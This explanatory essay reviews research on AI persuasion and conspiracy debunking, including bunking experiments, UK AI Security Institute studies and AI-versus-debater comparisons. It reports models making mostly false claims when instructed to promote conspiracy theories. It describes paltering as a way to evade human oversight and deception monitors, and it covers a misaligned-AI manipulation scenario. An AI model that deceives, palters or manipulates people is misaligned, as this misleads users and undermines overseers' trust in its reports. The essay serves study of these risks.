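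An AI model also did this fact-checking. Its ratings of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and a politically balanced group of Americans broadly endorsed its ratings of the bots. But it sometimes marked messages down for bias as well as error. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and labeled it subjective. The conspiracy studies largely avoided this problem by extracting specific claims before rating them.

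The less accurate American bot was also less persuasive, but its inaccuracy may not be the reason. The two bots promoted different candidates to different voters, and either difference could explain the result. Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The first two conspiracy studies are consistent with that, but they also suggest that truth is not much more compelling to people who are unsure.

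### Pennycook's 2024 guess

When the model was free to lie, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory moved about as far towards it as away from it. This counts against the simplest version of Pennycook's 2024 guess that falsehoods would be harder to argue for. His expectation that less fringe claims would be more open to abuse has held up better, since participants already found all of these claims partly credible. Some of the theories they chose might be true, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so arguing for a theory ("bunking") did not always mean arguing for a falsehood.

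The studies did not test Pennycook's example of persuading someone that the Earth is flat. Most people would rate that claim close to 0, and the researchers excluded anyone who rated their theory at 25 or below, so no participant was given a case for something they found absurd.

The nearest test comes from other researchers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with an adviser, usually an LLM, that argued for a right or a wrong answer. Advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer only if the participant had been very confident in their first answer. That fits the flat-Earth example, in which the listener is already sure, although reasoning puzzles are very different from conspiracy theories. Jones and colleagues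 also found that people who never learned the correct answers went along with a consistently wrong LLM 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

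## What follows for AI developers, platforms and AI safety?

The main lesson Pennycook and his eight co-authors drew for developers from the bunking experiments is that an AI will reliably favour the truth only if someone designs it to. Costello and colleagues found that ordinary guardrails did not stop most models from promoting conspiracy theories. They were especially concerned about products that shape what the public believes, such as search engines, chatbots, tutors and AI companions. They wrote that if the designers of these products told their models to mislead people, the models "would comply and likely succeed".

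GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, which shows that a capable model can resist such instructions. The researchers could observe its behaviour but not what OpenAI had done to produce it. When they told the other companies' models to promote a theory and allowed them to lie, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's factual claims were false, as were 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

The truth constraint is a simpler safeguard, but it was only a line in the model's instructions, so whoever writes the instructions can leave it out. Costello and colleagues described it as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined bad actors. A developer could instead train a model to stick to the truth regardless of its instructions. Customers would then find the safeguard harder to remove, but the developer could still train another model without it.

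A rule against false claims would not stop paltering either, and Costello and colleagues warn that an AI that monitors another AI for deception might miss it too. The monitor would have to check what an argument leaves out, which is much harder than checking single claims because every argument leaves something out. A charity's appeal is selective, and few people would want a chatbot to refuse to help write one. A developer that required balance would also have to decide what counts as balanced on disputed questions. Costello and colleagues call for deliberate design and "evidence-based policy oversight", but they don't say how much selectivity a developer should allow.

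### Platforms

In their 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that AI accounts could reply to people who post conspiracy theories, and that search engines could offer debunking to people who look them up. Rand told MIT Sloan that someone could also go to places where believers gather, such as Reddit, and invite them to talk with the AI, perhaps presenting it as a debate.

A quick response to conspiracy theories could be valuable. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) wrote that the theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in 2020. The experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings suggest that a chatbot can help within days of an event.

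Debunking might help a platform even when it does not change someone's mind. In the study that included social media posts, debunking made people less willing, on average, to share posts supporting their conspiracy theory, even if their belief had not fallen. Costello and colleagues therefore suggest that debunking bots might have an advantage over bots promoting conspiracy theories if the two competed online. But participants wrote these posts for the researchers and never published them, so it is less certain how people would behave on a real platform.

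A company that can correct beliefs on a large scale can also steer them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that giving everyone access to the same model would not solve this problem. The company that built the model could still decide which positions it argues for.

One reply is Stafford's argument, in *Language models are persuasive*, that people will stop trusting models that feed them made-up facts, and that those models will then stop being persuasive. The bunking studies partly support him, since people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. But in the first study, trust in AI rose more after bunking than after debunking. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader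 had lied. Trust would probably fall only if someone outside the conversation exposed the falsehoods.

Pennycook and his co-authors accept much of the objection. They warn in their joint paper that the companies providing leading models could mislead the public without losing its trust. Labelling AI-generated messages would probably offer little protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labels make such messages less persuasive.

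### Persuasion as an AI safety problem

Pennycook's research reached AI safety most directly through his work with FAR.AI. He mostly worries about people who use AI for bad ends, while AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might persuade people to help it or to overlook what it is doing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* touches on this danger when it describes paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as a possible threat to human oversight. People who supervise an AI often rely on its own account of its work, which could mislead them in this way.

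*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, from an online AI safety forum, describes a more extreme scenario, in which an AI could target a person's allies and social media feed as well as the person, so that most of what the person saw would come through the AI. The experiments Pennycook worked on are evidence that AI can persuade people, but they cannot show how likely this scenario is. Researchers told the model to argue for a position in each experiment, so the results don't show whether an AI would try to persuade people for reasons of its own.

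Developers test for some of these abilities themselves. In its Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models, but that it had seen no evidence that the model was better at it. Pennycook and his co-authors disputed the second point in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The odds that the model would change someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but Google had tested too few people to rule out chance. Pennycook and his co-authors thought the most likely explanation was that the new model was both more willing to manipulate people and more effective at it. Google's data are too weak to confirm this or rule it out.

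Google's report is about manipulation, while Pennycook and FAR.AI measure attempts at persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" to cover both manipulation and rational persuasion, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix the two.

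By Simon's definition, a chatbot that invents laboratory results about chemtrails is manipulating people. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is harder to classify because the listener can inspect the reasons the chatbot gives but not the ones it leaves out. Belief scores do not help, since an honest argument and a dishonest one can both raise them by 12 points. A developer that wants to allow persuasion but forbid manipulation has to examine how the model argued as well as how much people's beliefs changed.

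### What makes an AI persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has worked with universities on two large studies of political persuasion. Pennycook did not co-write either, though both cite his work. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the first study, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025, with Rand as one of its two senior authors. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to move them towards a set position. The researchers then compared their views with those of a control group.

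Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but instructions and further training could matter more:

- **Instructions.** Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well than facts.
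- **Further training.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of models whose weights anyone can download.
- **Personalisation.** Giving models information about the person added only 0.43 points on average.

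This training method made a small model that people can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore avoid a large company's safeguards.

The personalisation result is relevant to Pennycook's explanation of the debunking experiments. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's own explanation of their view, much as the debunking chatbot received each believer's reasons. No form of personalisation added more than a point. This suggests that knowing someone's reasons in advance may matter less than having plenty of evidence to offer. However, as in the Polish election experiment, the models could still respond to whatever people wrote. Particular pieces of evidence may also matter less to opinions on policy than to belief in a conspiracy theory.

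The models' claims were broadly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100 on accuracy, but the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

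The falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A better explanation for the errors is that models make more mistakes when they make many factual claims. If so, a developer could make a model less truthful by training it to persuade, even if nobody wanted it to deceive. Pennycook's warning about bad actors does not cover this case. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that developers need robust evaluation standards and should be open about how they train models.

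### AI against expert persuaders

In the second study, released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

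The debaters moved people 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI. The researchers then gave 43 debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted someone's view and what the AI would have said instead. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

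The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which fits the bunking result that people who are unsure respond to whatever looks like evidence.

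The result suggests that platforms could limit how much an AI says and how quickly it replies, a safeguard that would give people more time to think without requiring anyone to judge what is true. But this would also weaken debunking, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether slower replies help people spot false claims.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising money. Claude Opus 4.6 and the fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

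When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The debunking effect, by contrast, had not measurably faded after two months. Conspiracy beliefs may change more durably than political opinions, but nobody tracked the debunking effect for as long.

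Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the June results in *Import AI 462* for readers who follow AI research (Clark, 2026). He wrote that society will have to choose what to do with the technology, and that failing to choose is also a choice.

### Will anyone listen?

In all of these studies, the researchers paid people to talk to an AI. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and that this will limit both good and bad uses of AI.

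He also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. This would be a useful saving for a campaign, but persuasion would still be far from free, even though chatbots cost little to run. The estimate draws on survey experiments and a simulation, so costs in a live campaign might be quite different.

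Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, the effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

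Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, reaches the similar but more cautious conclusion that AI "probably" does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Linch counts capturing attention, building relationships and influencing large groups as part of persuasion, so a chatbot that wins over a paid participant has shown only one of the skills involved.

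The lack of observed effects is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is happening, because covert operations try to stay hidden and it is hard to tell what changed a voter's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public, but these reports don't show that the method works.

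There is also some evidence that people will keep talking once they have started. In the 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. But they had already agreed to take part in a survey, so this is weak evidence of how many strangers would answer a message from a bot. Visitors to DebunkBot were not paid, but they had sought it out. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how often AI persuasion happens and what it replaces.

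The strongest reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that some companies already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies behind popular chatbots do not have to find an audience as a campaign or a foreign government would. The difficulty of getting people to listen therefore offers little protection against the misuse that Costello and colleagues describe, in which a product's designers instruct it to mislead its users.

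Those users also keep coming back, which might make up for each conversation's effect fading. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. But in the bunking studies, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction.
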